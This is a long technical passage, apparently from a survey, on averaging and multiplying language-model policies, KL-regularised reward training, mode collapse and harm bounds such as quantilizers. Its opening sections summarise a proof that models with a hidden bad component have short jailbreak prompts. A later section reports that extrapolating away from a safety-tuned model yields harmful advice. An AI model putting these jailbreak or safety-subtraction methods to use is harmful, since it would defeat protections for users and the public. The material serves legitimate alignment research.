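A single model might also be a mixture in a different sense, with its distribution over complete texts, including prompts, being a hidden average of a safe component and an unsafe one. The prompt would then also be evidence about which component the text comes from. If a user writes three sentences that are each ten times more likely under the unsafe component, that component's weight is already 0.99 before the model writes anything.

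Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, work out what follows for attacks on aligned models. They write the model as αP₋ + (1−α)P₊, where P₋ is the badly behaved component and α its weight before any prompt, and they assume that every sentence has a true behaviour score between −1 and +1. Their main theorem needs three conditions:

- α is greater than zero, however small.
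- After every possible prompt, the expected score of P₋ is at most γ, a negative number.
- The components stay distinguishable. However much text P₋ has already written, KL(P₋‖P₊) for the next sentence is on average greater than some fixed β.

Under these conditions, for any ε above zero, there is a prompt of

(1/β) × (log 1/α + log 1/ε + log 4)

sentences that brings the expected score of the model's next sentence below γ + ε. The proof builds the prompt by sampling sentences from P₋. Each one multiplies the odds in favour of P₋ by roughly e^β, so the required length grows only with the logarithm of 1/α. At β = 5, making the bad component a thousand times rarer forces an attacker to add only about 1.4 sentences.

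Three further theorems cover common defences, the first two under stronger assumptions. A fixed system prompt that encourages good behaviour helps only in proportion to its length. In a conversation, the model's own well-behaved replies count as evidence for P₊, so the user needs more text in total than with a single prompt. Generating n answers and choosing the best-behaved one adds (log n)/β sentences to the prompt the user needs, or about one sentence for n = 100 and β = 5.

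Nobody knows how to extract such components from a real model, so Wolf and colleagues tested stand-ins. They fine-tuned a copy of Meta's Llama 2 13B chat to show the bad side of a trait they call agreeableness, and treated the unmodified chat model as P₊. When they fed the chat model text written by the bad copy, the chat model's distribution converged on the copy's, and its behaviour turned bad after roughly three sentences. A system prompt encouraging good behaviour delayed this by about one sentence. Across their experiments, plausible values ranged from 5 to 20 for β, and from about one in 66 million down to one in ten trillion for α. Even with the smallest β and the smallest α, and with ε = 0.1, the formula gives a prompt of fewer than seven sentences.

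A pretrained model without alignment training had a β about a fifth as large. Wolf and colleagues therefore conjecture that alignment training may make bad behaviour rarer but also easier to bring out with the right prompt.

The theorem assumes that a model can be split into two components, which is a weak assumption because any distribution can be expressed as an average of two others. It also assumes that one component misbehaves after *every* prompt, which is a strong assumption. The theorem implies that a model that behaves well after every prompt can't contain such a component. It therefore proves only that a model with such a component has a short jailbreak, not that every aligned model can be jailbroken. The Llama experiment is consistent with a hidden mixture, but a model that simply imitates the style of the preceding text would also drift towards the bad copy.

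Wolf and colleagues also acknowledge that their guarantee covers only the next sentence, that attackers can't sample from the true P₋, and that real behaviour is harder to score than in their framework. *Mission Impossible* (2024), a later statistical analysis of jailbreaking, treats harmfulness as dependent on users' preferences and how they use the model, which makes a single true score for each sentence harder to defend.

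### Multiplying token by token

Sampling exactly from a product is harder than sampling from an average, because the correct probability of the next token depends on everything that could come after it:

product(v | x) ∝ p₁(v | x)^w₁ × p₂(v | x)^w₂ × Z(xv)

Z(xv), the normaliser for the rest of the answer, is the sum of p₁(y | xv)^w₁ × p₂(y | xv)^w₂ over every possible continuation y. It is small when the policies would continue differently after v. A token-level product leaves this factor out because there are too many continuations to sum over.

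Suppose two policies write two-token answers, and each starts with token *a* or token *b* with probability 0.5. After *b*, they agree on the second token. After *a*, the first policy gives two possible second tokens probabilities of 0.99 and 0.01, and the second policy gives them 0.01 and 0.99. With equal weights, Z is 1 after *b* and 2 × √(0.99 × 0.01) ≈ 0.199 after *a*. The whole-answer product therefore starts with *a* only 0.199/1.199 ≈ 17% of the time. The token-level product starts with *a* 50% of the time, because the policies agree on the first token.

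The difference matters when a harmful answer and a safe one share an opening. Suppose the opening is "Here is how", which a base model usually follows with harmful instructions and a cautious model with a warning. The whole-answer product gives the harmful answer about 8% of the time, compared with 25% for the token-level product. The token-level rate is higher because the opening is sampled before the cautious model's low probability for harmful instructions has any effect.

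Alami, Abubaker and colleagues (2024) argue in *Investigating Regularization of Self-Play Language Models* that the numerator of a whole-answer product splits into one factor per token, but the normaliser does not. A token-level product instead divides by a separate normaliser at every step, and each one depends on the text so far. The two methods agree only if these normalisers multiply to the same number for every answer. *Depth-Entropy Guided Sampling for Training-Free LLM Reasoning* (2026) derives this exact condition for the related case of raising one policy to a power, and the same reasoning covers products.

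When the weights lie between zero and one, these normalisers are smallest where the policies disagree most, so dividing by them favours answers that pass through points where the policies disagree. In the example, this makes answers starting with *a* about five times too likely relative to those starting with *b*.

Extrapolation reverses the error. With γ = 2, the first policy has weight 2 and the second has weight −1, and Z after a is about 98. Under whole-answer extrapolation, 99% of answers then start with a, because a leads to an answer that is far likelier under the first policy than under the second. Under token-level extrapolation, half of answers still start with a. Image diffusion models, which build a picture in many small steps, have a similar gap.

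The problem arises even with a single policy. Lowering a model's temperature raises each next-token probability to a power and rescales, and Karan and Du (2025) prove in *Reasoning with Sampling* that this is not the same as raising the probabilities of whole answers to that power. The whole-answer rule weighs a possible next token by raising the probability of each completion to the power and then adding the results, whereas the token-level rule adds first and then takes the power. In an example like theirs, the first token *a* has one completion with probability 0.44, and the first token *b* has two completions with probability 0.28 each. Squaring the whole-answer probabilities gives *a* 55% of the total, since 0.44² exceeds 0.28² + 0.28². Squaring the next-token probabilities, 0.44 and 0.56, gives *a* only 38%.

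Chan and colleagues illustrate the gap with GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, in an experiment adapted from *Sequential Monte Carlo Steering of Large Language Models using Probabilistic Programs* (2023). They gave the model the prompts "My favorite physicist is" and "My favorite author is". The product should favour people who are both physicists and authors. They generated 200 completions using the token-level product, then scored each one by that product and by the product of the two probabilities for the complete string.

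The token-level scores were too high for "a great guy." and too low for "Carl Sagan.", an astronomer who also wrote popular books. Words like "a" and "my" are likely first words under both prompts, so multiplying token by token gives them high scores, even though the sentences they lead to are unlikely as a whole. The experimenters then scored the same completions with a prompt that stated the combination directly, "My favorite physicist and author is". The correlation with this prompt's probabilities was 0.958 for the whole-string scores and 0.090 for the token-level scores, the latter not statistically distinguishable from zero.

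This example uses one old model and one pair of prompts, chosen to have a small overlap. The gap may matter less when the two policies are similar. *Decoding-time Realignment of Language Models* (Liu, Guo and colleagues, 2024) multiplies a model's distribution by that of an aligned version of the same model. The paper calls the whole-answer product intractable and instead combines logits token by token, which doubles the time and memory needed for generation. In its experiments, the result behaved very much like a model retrained to the corresponding strength of alignment. This compares the method with the whole-answer product only indirectly, because the retrained model is also an approximation of that product.

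### Sampling from the whole-answer product

One way to correct the token-level product's errors is *importance sampling*. The developer generates many answers from a distribution that is easy to sample from, then weights each by its unnormalised probability under the target divided by its probability under the easy distribution. Choosing among the answers in proportion to these weights approximates sampling from the target. When the easy distribution is the token-level product, each answer's weight is the product of its step-by-step normalisers. In the two-token example, answers starting with a get a weight of 0.199 and answers starting with b get 1, which restores the correct 17%.

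Importance sampling becomes expensive when the two distributions are far apart. Chan and colleagues cite a proof that the number of samples needed for a good approximation grows exponentially with the KL divergence of the target from the easy distribution. *Sequential Monte Carlo* reduces the waste by dropping unpromising answers before they are finished. Chan and colleagues' version works as follows:

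1. Start a number of empty answers, called particles, in parallel.
2. Extend each particle by one token drawn from the token-level product.
3. Multiply the particle's weight by the normaliser for that step, which lowers the weight wherever the policies disagree.
4. If the weights have become too uneven, draw a new set of particles from the current one in proportion to the weights, and then make the weights equal. This copies promising particles and drops others.
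5. Repeat from step 2 until every answer is complete, then choose one in proportion to the final weights.

The result is an approximation that approaches the exact whole-answer product as the number of particles grows. The method can't look ahead, so it penalises a bad opening only after the disagreement appears, and can then recover only if another particle started differently.

On a task of writing JSON, a single answer from an 8-billion-parameter Llama model took 0.33 seconds. Combining two prompts token by token took 1.9 seconds, and sequential Monte Carlo took 4.6 seconds with 10 particles and 19.5 seconds with 75. If two models split text into different tokens, sequential Monte Carlo has to work byte by byte, which took 76 to 155 seconds per answer with 10 particles. The quality of the approximation levelled off at about 10 to 25 particles. Turning off step 4 made almost no difference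 to accuracy, which suggests that at this scale most of the benefit comes from the weights.

Karan and Du instead use *Markov chain Monte Carlo* to sample from powers of a single model. They start with a draft, pick a random position, rewrite everything after it, and accept or reject the new version according to the ratio of the two versions' probabilities. The unknown normaliser cancels out of that ratio. On maths, coding and science questions, the answers were nearly as good as those of a model trained with reinforcement learning, and in some cases better. But the method rewrites each answer many times, and the number of rewrites needed can grow exponentially with the length of the text. *Sample Where You Struggle* (Guo, Guo and colleagues, 2026) makes the method up to 12.6 times faster by concentrating the rewriting on positions where the model is uncertain.

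Another approach does the extra computation once, during training. *Amortizing intractable inference in large language models* (Hu, Jain et al., 2023) fine-tunes a language model as a *generative flow network* (GFlowNet), which learns to produce each answer with probability proportional to a reward. To sample from a product, the developer sets the reward to p₁(x)^w₁ × p₂(x)^w₂, which is easy to compute for any answer.

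The training compares versions of the same answer cut off at different points. If the model samples correctly, the ratio between its probabilities for two of these versions equals the ratio between their rewards. The loss is the squared difference between the logarithms of the two ratios, summed over all pairs of cut-off points. The normaliser cancels here too, so training never needs to calculate it. A model with zero loss on every answer samples from the exact product, one token at a time and at the ordinary speed.

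Hu and colleagues compared GFlowNet training with standard reinforcement learning in a simple test. They asked a 6-billion-parameter model for random whole numbers up to 100, which it produced very unevenly. Reinforcement learning taught it to give valid numbers but left them uneven, because every valid number earned the same reward. GFlowNet training taught it to produce the numbers nearly evenly, with a KL divergence from the uniform distribution of about 0.0001, down from 3.37. In another experiment, they trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model to sample whole sentences from a power of its own distribution. At low temperatures, it found likelier sentences than the best standard search method. When that method had five times the computing power, the two found similarly likely sentences, but the trained model's were more varied. Hu and colleagues tested no model larger than 6 billion parameters,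 and they describe finding good answers to learn from as an open problem.

Alami and colleagues tried the technique on a product of two models while studying self-play, in which a model repeatedly learns to prefer human answers to those of its earlier versions. One variant instead used answers from a product of the previous version and the original model. They fine-tuned a 2-billion-parameter model to sample from this product, using 1,000 prompts and 10 passes through the data each time. Performance got worse from the second round onwards. They concluded that the fine-tuning needed more work to sample the product accurately, and suggested trying an average instead, which they noted is trivial to sample from.

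## Why reward training multiplies, and how it loses variety

Reward training starts from a reference model and aims for a policy that earns high rewards while staying close to that model. Under the usual KL penalty, the best possible policy multiplies the reference model's probability for each whole answer by a factor that grows with the answer's reward. If training succeeds, a single model learns this product and can sample from it at ordinary speed. The same multiplication helps explain *mode collapse*, in which a trained model concentrates on one or a few kinds of output when many would be equally good.

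### The exponential tilt

Let ref be the reference model, r(x) the reward for output x, and β a positive number that sets the strength of the penalty. The usual objective for a policy q is

J(q) = Σ q(x) r(x) − β KL(q‖ref)

where the first term is the average reward of the policy's outputs. The best policy is the *exponential tilt* of the reference model:

tilt(x) = ref(x) × exp(r(x)/β) / Z

Dymetman (2026), in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, gives a short proof. Substituting the tilt into the definition of KL divergence gives

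KL(q‖tilt) = KL(q‖ref) − (1/β) Σ q(x) r(x) + log Z

Multiplying by −β and rearranging gives

J(q) = β log Z − β KL(q‖tilt)

Only the last term depends on q. It is zero when q is the tilt and negative otherwise, so the tilt is the unique best policy. If the network can't represent the tilt exactly, the best policy it can represent is the one with the smallest KL(q‖tilt).

Suppose the reference is the base model from the earlier example, which gives the helpful answer probability 0.60, the refusal 0.10 and the harmful answer 0.30. Suppose also that their rewards are 1, 0.5 and 0. At β = 0.5 the three factors are about 7.39, 2.72 and 1, and the tilt is about (0.89, 0.05, 0.06).

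The effect of a given β depends on how accurate the reference model already is. When a checker gives correct answers a reward of 1 and wrong ones 0, the tilt multiplies the odds of a correct answer by e^(1/β). Dymetman calculates that reaching 90% correct takes a β of about 0.23 if the reference model is right 10% of the time, and about 0.45 if it is right half the time.

### Changing the penalty after training

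Once a developer has trained a model with one value of β, the optimum for any other value follows without more training. Liu and colleagues, whose decoding method the previous section described, prove this as follows. The ratio trained(x)/ref(x) is proportional to exp(r(x)/β). Changing the penalty from β to β/λ raises that factor to the power λ, so the new optimum is proportional to

ref(x) × [trained(x)/ref(x)]^λ = trained(x)^λ × ref(x)^(1−λ)

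For λ between 0 and 1, this is a geometric mixture of the reference and the trained model. For λ above 1, it is an extrapolation, with the same formula as guidance at γ = λ. In the example, λ = 0.5 gives (0.78, 0.08, 0.14), the optimum at β = 1, and λ = 2 gives (0.97, 0.02, 0.01), the optimum at β = 0.25. An average of the two models generally isn't the optimum for any β.

The formula agreed with retrained models even for λ above 1. Liu and colleagues started from a summarisation model trained with β = 0.1, varied λ from 0.5 to 10, and had Google's PaLM 2 judge summaries of 1,000 texts. A penalty weaker than 0.1 produced better summaries with both the formula and retraining.

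Large values of λ made the text worse in other experiments. When asked how to make a fake credit card, a 7-billion-parameter chat model gave instructions at λ = 0 and a clear warning at λ = 1, but at λ = 10 the warning contained garbled words. In a task of rewriting lists of arguments as prose, λ = 2 reduced invented content, but λ = 5 made the model copy the arguments word for word and add stray characters. The formula is exact only if the first model reached its optimum, and extrapolation multiplies any error in that model's log-probabilities by λ.

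### Combining policies trained for different rewards

Suppose a developer trains one policy for helpfulness and another for harmlessness, using the same reference model and the same β. Each policy is then a tilt of the reference by its own reward. With weights that sum to one, their product satisfies

p₁(x)^w₁ × p₂(x)^w₂ ∝ ref(x) × exp([w₁r₁(x) + w₂r₂(x)]/β)

The right-hand side is the optimum for the weighted sum of the two rewards. *Decoding-Time Language Model Alignment with Multiple Objectives* (Shi, Chen and colleagues, 2024) uses this result to serve users with different priorities without retraining a model for each.

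The weights must sum to one so that the reference model appears exactly once. If the policies had different values of β, the reward with the smaller β would count for more than its weight suggests. The policies must also be close to their optima. Shi and colleagues prove that if each policy's log-probabilities are within L of the optimal ones, and KL(ref‖policy) is at most C for both the trained and the optimal policy, then the product falls short of the best possible score by at most 2e^C × L. At C = 3 the multiplier is about 40, so the guarantee weakens quickly as policies move away from the reference.

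The experiments combined the models token by token, choosing the most likely token at each step. An equally weighted product of three 7-billion-parameter models, trained for helpfulness, harmlessness and humour, earned 12.8% more reward overall than a single model made by averaging their parameters. Retraining on the combined reward balanced harmlessness against humour better than the product did.

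They also combined a coding model with two larger models, one trained for safety and one for general answer quality. The coding model had learned by imitation instead of from rewards, so the theorem's conditions did not hold. With a weight of 0.75 on the coding model, the product beat the coding model alone on all four tests. Toxicity fell from 5 to 0.58, and the coding, maths and reasoning scores rose by between 8% and 33%. With equal weights, however, the product scored 21.95 on coding, below all three models' scores of 41.68, 26.2 and 27.4, but scored higher than any of them on reasoning. An average, which picks one of the three models at random to write each whole answer, could not have produced either of these equal-weight results, because its expected score lies between the models' scores.

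Negative weights also work, which creates a risk. Shi and colleagues combined a policy trained for better answers with one trained for safer answers, using weights of 5 and −4 to extrapolate away from the safer one. The harmlessness score fell from −8.26 to −14.88, and the model gave enthusiastic advice on burning down a house. Anyone who can read the token probabilities of two such models can therefore use the safer one to produce more harmful answers.

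*MPO* (Wang, Gui and colleagues, 2025) extends the method to cases where nobody has chosen the weights. It puts the rewards on a common scale, then looks for the policy whose lowest score on any of them is as high as possible. The solution is again a product, with the weights that minimise the average of log Z over prompts. In the paper's tests, this performed about as well as or better than retraining for the lowest-scoring reward, with much less computation.

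On their scale, the reward for policy pₖ is β log(pₖ/ref). Substituting this into the objective reduces it to −β times the largest KL(q‖pₖ), so the method finds the policy q that minimises the largest divergence from any member. This gives staying close to a harmful member the same importance as staying close to any other. The method also selects weights that give a small normaliser, which allows a product to be riskier than all its members.

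### Other penalties lead to other rules

The product is optimal because the penalty is a KL divergence with the new policy as the first distribution. Shi and colleagues cover a wider family of penalties, β Σ ref(x) f(q(x)/ref(x)), where f is a convex function. If f′ is the slope of f, the best policy q for a weighted sum of rewards satisfies

f′(q(x)/ref(x)) = Σᵢ wᵢ f′(pᵢ(x)/ref(x)) + constant

The usual penalty has f(u) = u log u, whose slope is log u + 1, so the rule averages logarithms and gives the product. Reversing the KL divergence gives f(u) = −log u, whose slope is −1/u, so the rule averages reciprocals, much as the harmonic mean does in the earlier family of rules.

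With the chi-squared penalty, f(u) = (u − 1)², the slope of f is linear in u, and the formula gives the arithmetic average of the policies. Averaging is therefore the right way to combine rewards under that penalty, as long as no policy has reduced an output's probability to zero. A large enough reward difference causes this, and the formula then fails. For this reason, Shi and colleagues exclude the chi-squared and total variation penalties by requiring f to be a *barrier function*, which in effect makes its slope infinitely steep as a probability approaches zero.

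Their simplest example shows what goes wrong without a barrier. Suppose there is no penalty and four answers are possible. The first reward gives answer A a score of 1 and answer B a score of −1, and the second reward does the opposite. Of the other two answers, C and D, one scores ½ on both rewards and the other scores 0 on both. The policy trained on the first reward always produces A, and the policy trained on the second always produces B. The best compromise is whichever of C and D scores ½, but neither policy indicates which one that is, so no rule for combining the policies can reliably find it.

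### Collapse can be the correct solution

GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, ask whether the usual objective has a varied solution at all, even with unlimited computing power and perfect training. They compare two outputs x and y under the tilt. The normaliser cancels, leaving

log [tilt(x)/tilt(y)] = log [ref(x)/ref(y)] + [r(x) − r(y)]/β

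Suppose the reference model makes two answers equally likely, and their rewards are 1.0 and 0.9. After training, the first answer is about 2.7 times as likely as the second at β = 0.1, and about 22,000 times as likely at β = 0.01. The ratio of their probabilities grows exponentially with the difference in reward, so a policy that has reached its optimum may almost always give one answer even when another is nearly as good.

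If two answers have the same reward, the optimal policy keeps the reference model's odds between them for any β, so an answer that was 100 times rarer than the other stays 100 times rarer. A rarer answer becomes as likely as a common one only if it has a higher reward and β has a particular value. In one of GX-Chen and colleagues' simulations, the common answer had a reward of 0.75 and the rare one 1.0. The formula predicted that the policy would start to prefer the rare answer when β fell below about 0.13, and the switch occurred between 0.15 and 0.10.

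In the near-tie case, training removes variety that the reference model had, while in the equal-reward case it only fails to add variety among the good answers. GX-Chen and colleagues count both as collapse because they define a varied policy as one that gives every high-reward output a high probability. Someone who wants only to preserve the reference model's variety has no reason to object to the equal-reward case.

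### Why keeping every output possible is not enough

A policy trained with a KL penalty can still collapse. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) correctly proves that if the reference model gives every output some probability, the optimal policy does too, since the exponential factor is never zero. It concludes that the policy cannot collapse onto a single output or a few, but this does not follow, because a probability above zero can still be too small to matter. In the example with rewards of 1.0 and 0.9, the odds at β = 0.001 are about 10⁴³ to 1, so nobody would ever see the second answer.

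The reply holds when β is large compared with the differences in reward. An output's probability under the tilt is at least its reference probability times e^(−d/β), where d is the gap between its reward and the highest reward. With d = 0.1 and β = 1, the output keeps at least 90% of its reference probability. But developers often use much weaker penalties. *Lecture 10* of the RLHF Book describes current practice as a small fixed β, or no KL term in many recipes for training reasoning models.

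Averaging is a more direct way to keep an answer's probability from falling too low. If a developer sends a tenth of requests to the reference model, the second answer in the example appears about 5% of the time even at β = 0.01. A product with the same weights, 0.9 on the trained model and 0.1 on the reference, still makes the first answer about 8,100 times as likely as the second. But averaging also restores a tenth of the reference model's harmful outputs.

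### Why reversing the penalty may not help

Another common proposal is to replace the usual penalty, KL(q‖ref), known as the *reverse* KL divergence, with the *forward* KL divergence, KL(ref‖q). Textbooks describe minimising reverse KL as "mode-seeking" and forward KL as "mass-covering". GX-Chen and colleagues point out that this description applies when the model is too simple to match its target. For example, a single bell curve fitted to two peaks settles on one peak under reverse KL and spreads over both under forward KL. A flexible enough model can match the target under either, so the important question is what the target is.

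With a forward-KL penalty, the optimum is no longer an exponential tilt. It is

q(x) = β ref(x) / (Λ − r(x))

where Λ is a number above the highest reward, chosen so that the probabilities sum to one. Equal rewards again preserve the reference model's odds. As β shrinks, Λ approaches the highest reward, and the probability concentrates on the outputs that earn it. GX-Chen and colleagues also prove that training with this penalty does not, in general, minimise a forward KL divergence to any fixed target, so the policy need not inherit the mass-covering behaviour.

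The formulas nevertheless predict a much slower collapse under the forward penalty. If the answers with rewards of 1.0 and 0.9 are the only two possible outputs, and the reference model makes them equally likely, the odds at the optimum are as follows:

| β | Usual (reverse) KL penalty | Forward KL penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.7 to 1 | 2.4 to 1 |
| 0.01 | 22,000 to 1 | 20 to 1 |
| 0.001 | about 10⁴³ to 1 | 200 to 1 |

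Reversing the penalty therefore makes a large difference for near-ties, and none for answers with equal rewards.

### Correcting the rewards

GX-Chen and colleagues propose to change the rewards so that all good answers become equally likely at the optimum. Their method, Mode Anchored Reward Augmentation (MARA), works on each batch of sampled answers:

1. Set a threshold for what counts as a good answer.
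2. Among the good answers, choose as the anchor z the one that the reference model makes most likely.
3. Replace the reward of every good answer x with r(z) + β [log ref(z) − log ref(x)].
4. Leave all other rewards unchanged, and train as usual.

The correction raises the reward of rarer good answers by exactly enough to cancel their low reference probability. Substituting the corrected reward into the tilt gives every good answer the same weight, ref(z) × exp(r(z)/β).

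In the first test, a 3-billion-parameter model had to pick 1 or 2 at random and was rewarded for any correctly formatted answer. Across several penalty strengths, all but one of the ordinary training runs ended up producing only one number. With MARA, many runs produced both numbers almost equally often and were just as accurate in format. The theory doesn't fully explain the ordinary runs. Both answers earned the same reward, so the optimum should have kept the reference model's odds. Most of the collapsed runs settled on 1, which was more likely at the start, but not all did, and the optimum alone can't explain a switch to 2.

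In the second test, they trained a 1.7-billion-parameter chat model on open-ended requests and sampled ten answers to each test question. A separate reward model scored the answers:

| Training method | Separate reward score | Distinct kinds of answer out of 10 | Semantic diversity |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 1.17 | 4.01 | 0.220 |
| GRPO, a standard method | 1.32 | 3.96 | 0.193 |
| MARA with reverse KL | 1.45 | 4.14 | 0.186 |
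| MARA with forward KL | 1.60 | 4.62 | 0.193 |

The forward-KL version improved quality and gave more kinds of answers, although the standard error on that number was about 0.25. Its semantic diversity, which measures how much the answers differ in meaning, stayed below the base model's.

The third test used models that design drug molecules, with each run limited to 10,000 reward evaluations. On one task, MARA found an average of 6,834 unique high-scoring molecules, compared with 6,569 for an established method. Broader measures of chemical variety did not improve, and on a second task the established method found more molecules at one of the three settings tested. These gains are small, and MARA's clearest success remains the task of choosing between two numbers.

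MARA also has a conceptual problem, because it gives equal probability to each good text rather than each idea. If one solution has a thousand acceptable wordings and another has one, the second gets about a thousandth of the probability. The method also raises the probability of rare answers that a reward model wrongly scores as good, so the accuracy of the reward matters more.

### Collapse on the way to the optimum

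Training can also lose variety before it reaches its optimum, or because it can't reach it. Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, argue that the cause is the expected reward itself. They consider a policy that chooses directly among outcomes and adjusts its logits by small steps towards a higher average reward. If aᵢ is outcome i's reward minus the policy's current average, then

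rate of change of log(pᵢ/pⱼ) = pᵢaᵢ − pⱼaⱼ

Each outcome's probability multiplies its update, so a more likely outcome gains faster than an equally good but rarer one. Suppose two good answers start at 40% and 20% and a bad answer starts at 40%, with rewards of 1, 1 and 0. Solving the equation shows that by the time the bad answer has fallen to 1%, the odds between the good answers have grown from 2 to 1 to about 8 to 1. When it reaches 0.1%, they are about 23 to 1. Filtering out the bad answer would have kept the odds at 2 to 1.

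A KL penalty changes the training objective, and the new optimum restores the reference model's odds between equally good answers. Sinha and colleagues therefore go too far, for training with such a penalty, when they call this collapse inevitable and say that their equation holds regardless of KL regularisation, as long as the objective remains expected reward. But the penalty's corrective effect on an answer is proportional to β and to the answer's current probability. With a small β, it hardly affects answers that have already become rare, and training may stop long before they recover.

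Their remedy is to divide each reward by the current probability of its outcome, estimated from how often it appears in a batch. The policy then settles on probabilities proportional to the rewards, the same target as the generative flow networks described earlier. Two outcomes with rewards of 1.0 and 0.9 get probabilities of about 53% and 47%. On a two-dimensional grid with four equally good regions, GRPO put most of its probability on one region despite a bonus for randomness. The corrected version found all four and reduced the distance to the target distribution from 0.028 to 0.003.

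If probability is proportional to reward, a thousand mediocre answers with a reward of 0.1 together receive ten times the probability of ten excellent answers with a reward of 1. The method also requires a way to recognise when two answers are the same outcome. If every long answer in a batch is worded differently and counts as a separate outcome, they all have the same estimated frequency, and the correction doesn't change their relative rewards.

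Dymetman argues that variety is also lost because of limits on what models can represent. If a checker marks each answer right or wrong and there is no penalty, every policy that is always right earns the same score, whether it gives one correct answer or thousands. As β approaches zero, the tilt approaches the reference model restricted to correct answers, with their relative odds unchanged. A language model that writes one token at a time may be unable to represent that distribution, but it can easily memorise a single correct answer. When β is small, a slight gain in accuracy outweighs a large loss of variety.

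He demonstrates this with sequences of three tokens, each of which can be 0, 1 or 2. A sequence is correct if its first and last tokens match, so 9 of the 27 sequences are correct. The policy chooses each token based only on the previous one, so its choice of the last token can't depend directly on the first. At β = 0.2, the best policy that training found put 97% of its probability on 000, 111 and 222. At β = 0.1, the best one put 97% on 000 alone.

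The policy of the same type that minimises forward KL from the filtered reference model covers the correct sequences much better, but it is correct only 39% of the time. A developer who treats incorrect outputs as harmful could hardly accept that tradeoff. Dymetman describes collapse at small β as a qualitative prediction, not a formal guarantee, and large language models are far more flexible than his example.

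### Choosing a different divergence to the target

In *Whatever Remains Must Be True*, Kruszewski, Erbacher and colleagues (2025), including Dymetman, blame the loss of variety on the reverse KL divergence that ordinary training uses to approach its target. They consider the target itself, the reference model restricted to correct answers, a good one. Their method keeps this target but minimises one of the α-divergences introduced earlier. Values of α near 1 behave like reverse KL and favour accuracy, while values near 0 behave like forward KL and favour coverage.

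They trained a 7-billion-parameter model on about 10,000 problems in Lean, a language in which a computer can check mathematical proofs, and tested it on 200 more. The model trained using GRPO without a KL penalty solved far more problems than the starting model on the first attempt, but the starting model overtook it when both had 16 attempts. On one problem, the GRPO model produced the same proof in all 16 attempts. Training with α = 0.25 improved first-attempt accuracy less than GRPO did, but the resulting model solved more problems within 256 attempts than models trained with any other method. With α = 0.999, the results resembled GRPO's.

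GRPO with a KL penalty of β = 0.1 also preserved coverage well, so the worst losses can be avoided without changing the divergence. This fits Dymetman's point that an objective with no penalty gives the same score to varied and repetitive correct policies. The results come from one model and one task, in which a computer can check every answer.

*The Choice of Divergence* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) changes the penalty for moving away from the initial policy, rather than the divergence to a filtered target. The penalty uses forward KL or the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which compares both distributions with their average, and is estimated from samples drawn from the initial policy. On maths problems and database queries, this improved both first-attempt accuracy and success over many attempts. GX-Chen and colleagues' analysis does not predict an advantage for forward KL when all correct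 answers earn the same reward, because both penalties then lead to the same relative odds among those answers at the optimum. The improvement probably arises because the samples keep exposing the model to answers it has stopped producing, which Li and colleagues compare to rehearsal. A reverse-KL penalty estimated from the model's own outputs lacks those answers.

A policy that covers every good answer usually also gives more probability to bad ones. Kruszewski and colleagues acknowledge that their method follows the checker less strictly. This does little harm in theorem proving, where the checker can discard failed proofs, but they warn that it could matter more when developers use such training to align a model's behaviour.

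## Limits on harm when a reward or a model is wrong

A reward model may give a harmful answer a high score, and one of several combined models may be faulty or malicious. A developer who can't list the possible errors in advance can still ask how far a rule can raise the probability of a harmful output above a trusted model's. If new(x) ≤ M × trusted(x) for every output x, then adding up over any set H of harmful outputs gives

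new(H) ≤ M × trusted(H)

The ratio new(x)/trusted(x) is called a *density ratio*, and M is an upper limit on it. This limit holds for every definition of harm, as does the formula for an average's risk.

### How far each rule can raise a rare harm

Suppose the trusted model produces harmful outputs one time in a million. If a new policy is averaged in with weight ε, the risk rises by at most ε. With ε = 0.01, the worst case is a risk of about 1%, which is 10,000 times the original. An average therefore limits the increase in risk, but not the ratio of the new risk to the old. A product limits neither, because if the new policy puts all its probability on one harmful output, the product does too, however small the new policy's weight.

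A *quantilizer* draws at random from the trusted model's best outputs, as ranked by a reward. If it keeps a fraction q of the trusted model's probability, no output becomes more than 1/q times as likely as it was under the trusted model. This is because the trusted model is an average of the quantilizer, with weight q, and the distribution over discarded outputs, with weight 1 − q, so trusted(x) is at least q × quantilizer(x). At q = 0.01, a risk of one in a million becomes at most one in ten thousand. Generating n answers and keeping the best one multiplies the risk by at most n, because a harmful answer can be chosen only if at least one of the n draws is harmful.

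The exponential tilt, the optimum of reward training with the usual KL penalty, multiplies an output's probability by exp(r(x)/β)/Z. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the exponential is at most e^(1/β) and Z is at least 1, so the factor is at most e^(1/β). This limit is about 7.4 at β = 0.5, 22,000 at β = 0.1 and 485 million at β = 0.05. The factor comes close to it only if the trusted model's usual answers earn almost no reward. If the trusted model's outputs have average reward m, Z is at least e^(m/β), which lowers the limit to e^((1−m)/β). With m = 0.7 and β = 0.05, the limit is about 400.

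| Rule | Highest possible risk, if the trusted model's risk is one in a million |
|---|---|
| Average, new policy's share 0.01 | 1% |
| Product, new policy's weight 0.01 | 100% |
| Quantilizer, q = 0.01 | 0.01% |
| Tilt, β = 0.5 | 0.0007% |
| Tilt, β = 0.1 | 2.2% |
| Tilt, β = 0.05 | 99.8% |
| Any policy with a KL divergence of at most 4.6 | 38% |

The last row shows that a limit on KL divergence is weaker than a limit on the largest density ratio, because it restricts only the average logarithm of the ratio. The quantilizer in the table has a KL divergence from the trusted model of at most log 100, or about 4.6 *nats* (the unit for KL divergences that use natural logarithms). Another policy with the same KL divergence could be harmful 38% of the time.

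### Quantilizers

Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) proposed quantilizers for cases where an objective leaves out things that the operators care about. MIRI's *New paper* (2015), which announced her work, states that the expected cost of relying on a 0.01-quantilizer is at most 100 times that of relying on the trusted distribution. No rule with the same limit on density ratios earns a higher average reward, because a q-quantilizer applies the full permitted factor of 1/q to the highest-ranked outputs until the total probability reaches 1.

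*Embedded Agency* (2019) compares the method to picking at random from a large heap of apples, only one of which is rotten. The pick is very likely safe even if nobody can be sure that any particular apple is good. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017) gives a related result for an agent that visits every state, picks one at random from those with a high observed reward, and stays in it. The agent's average loss is close to zero if the observed reward is false in only a small fraction of states.

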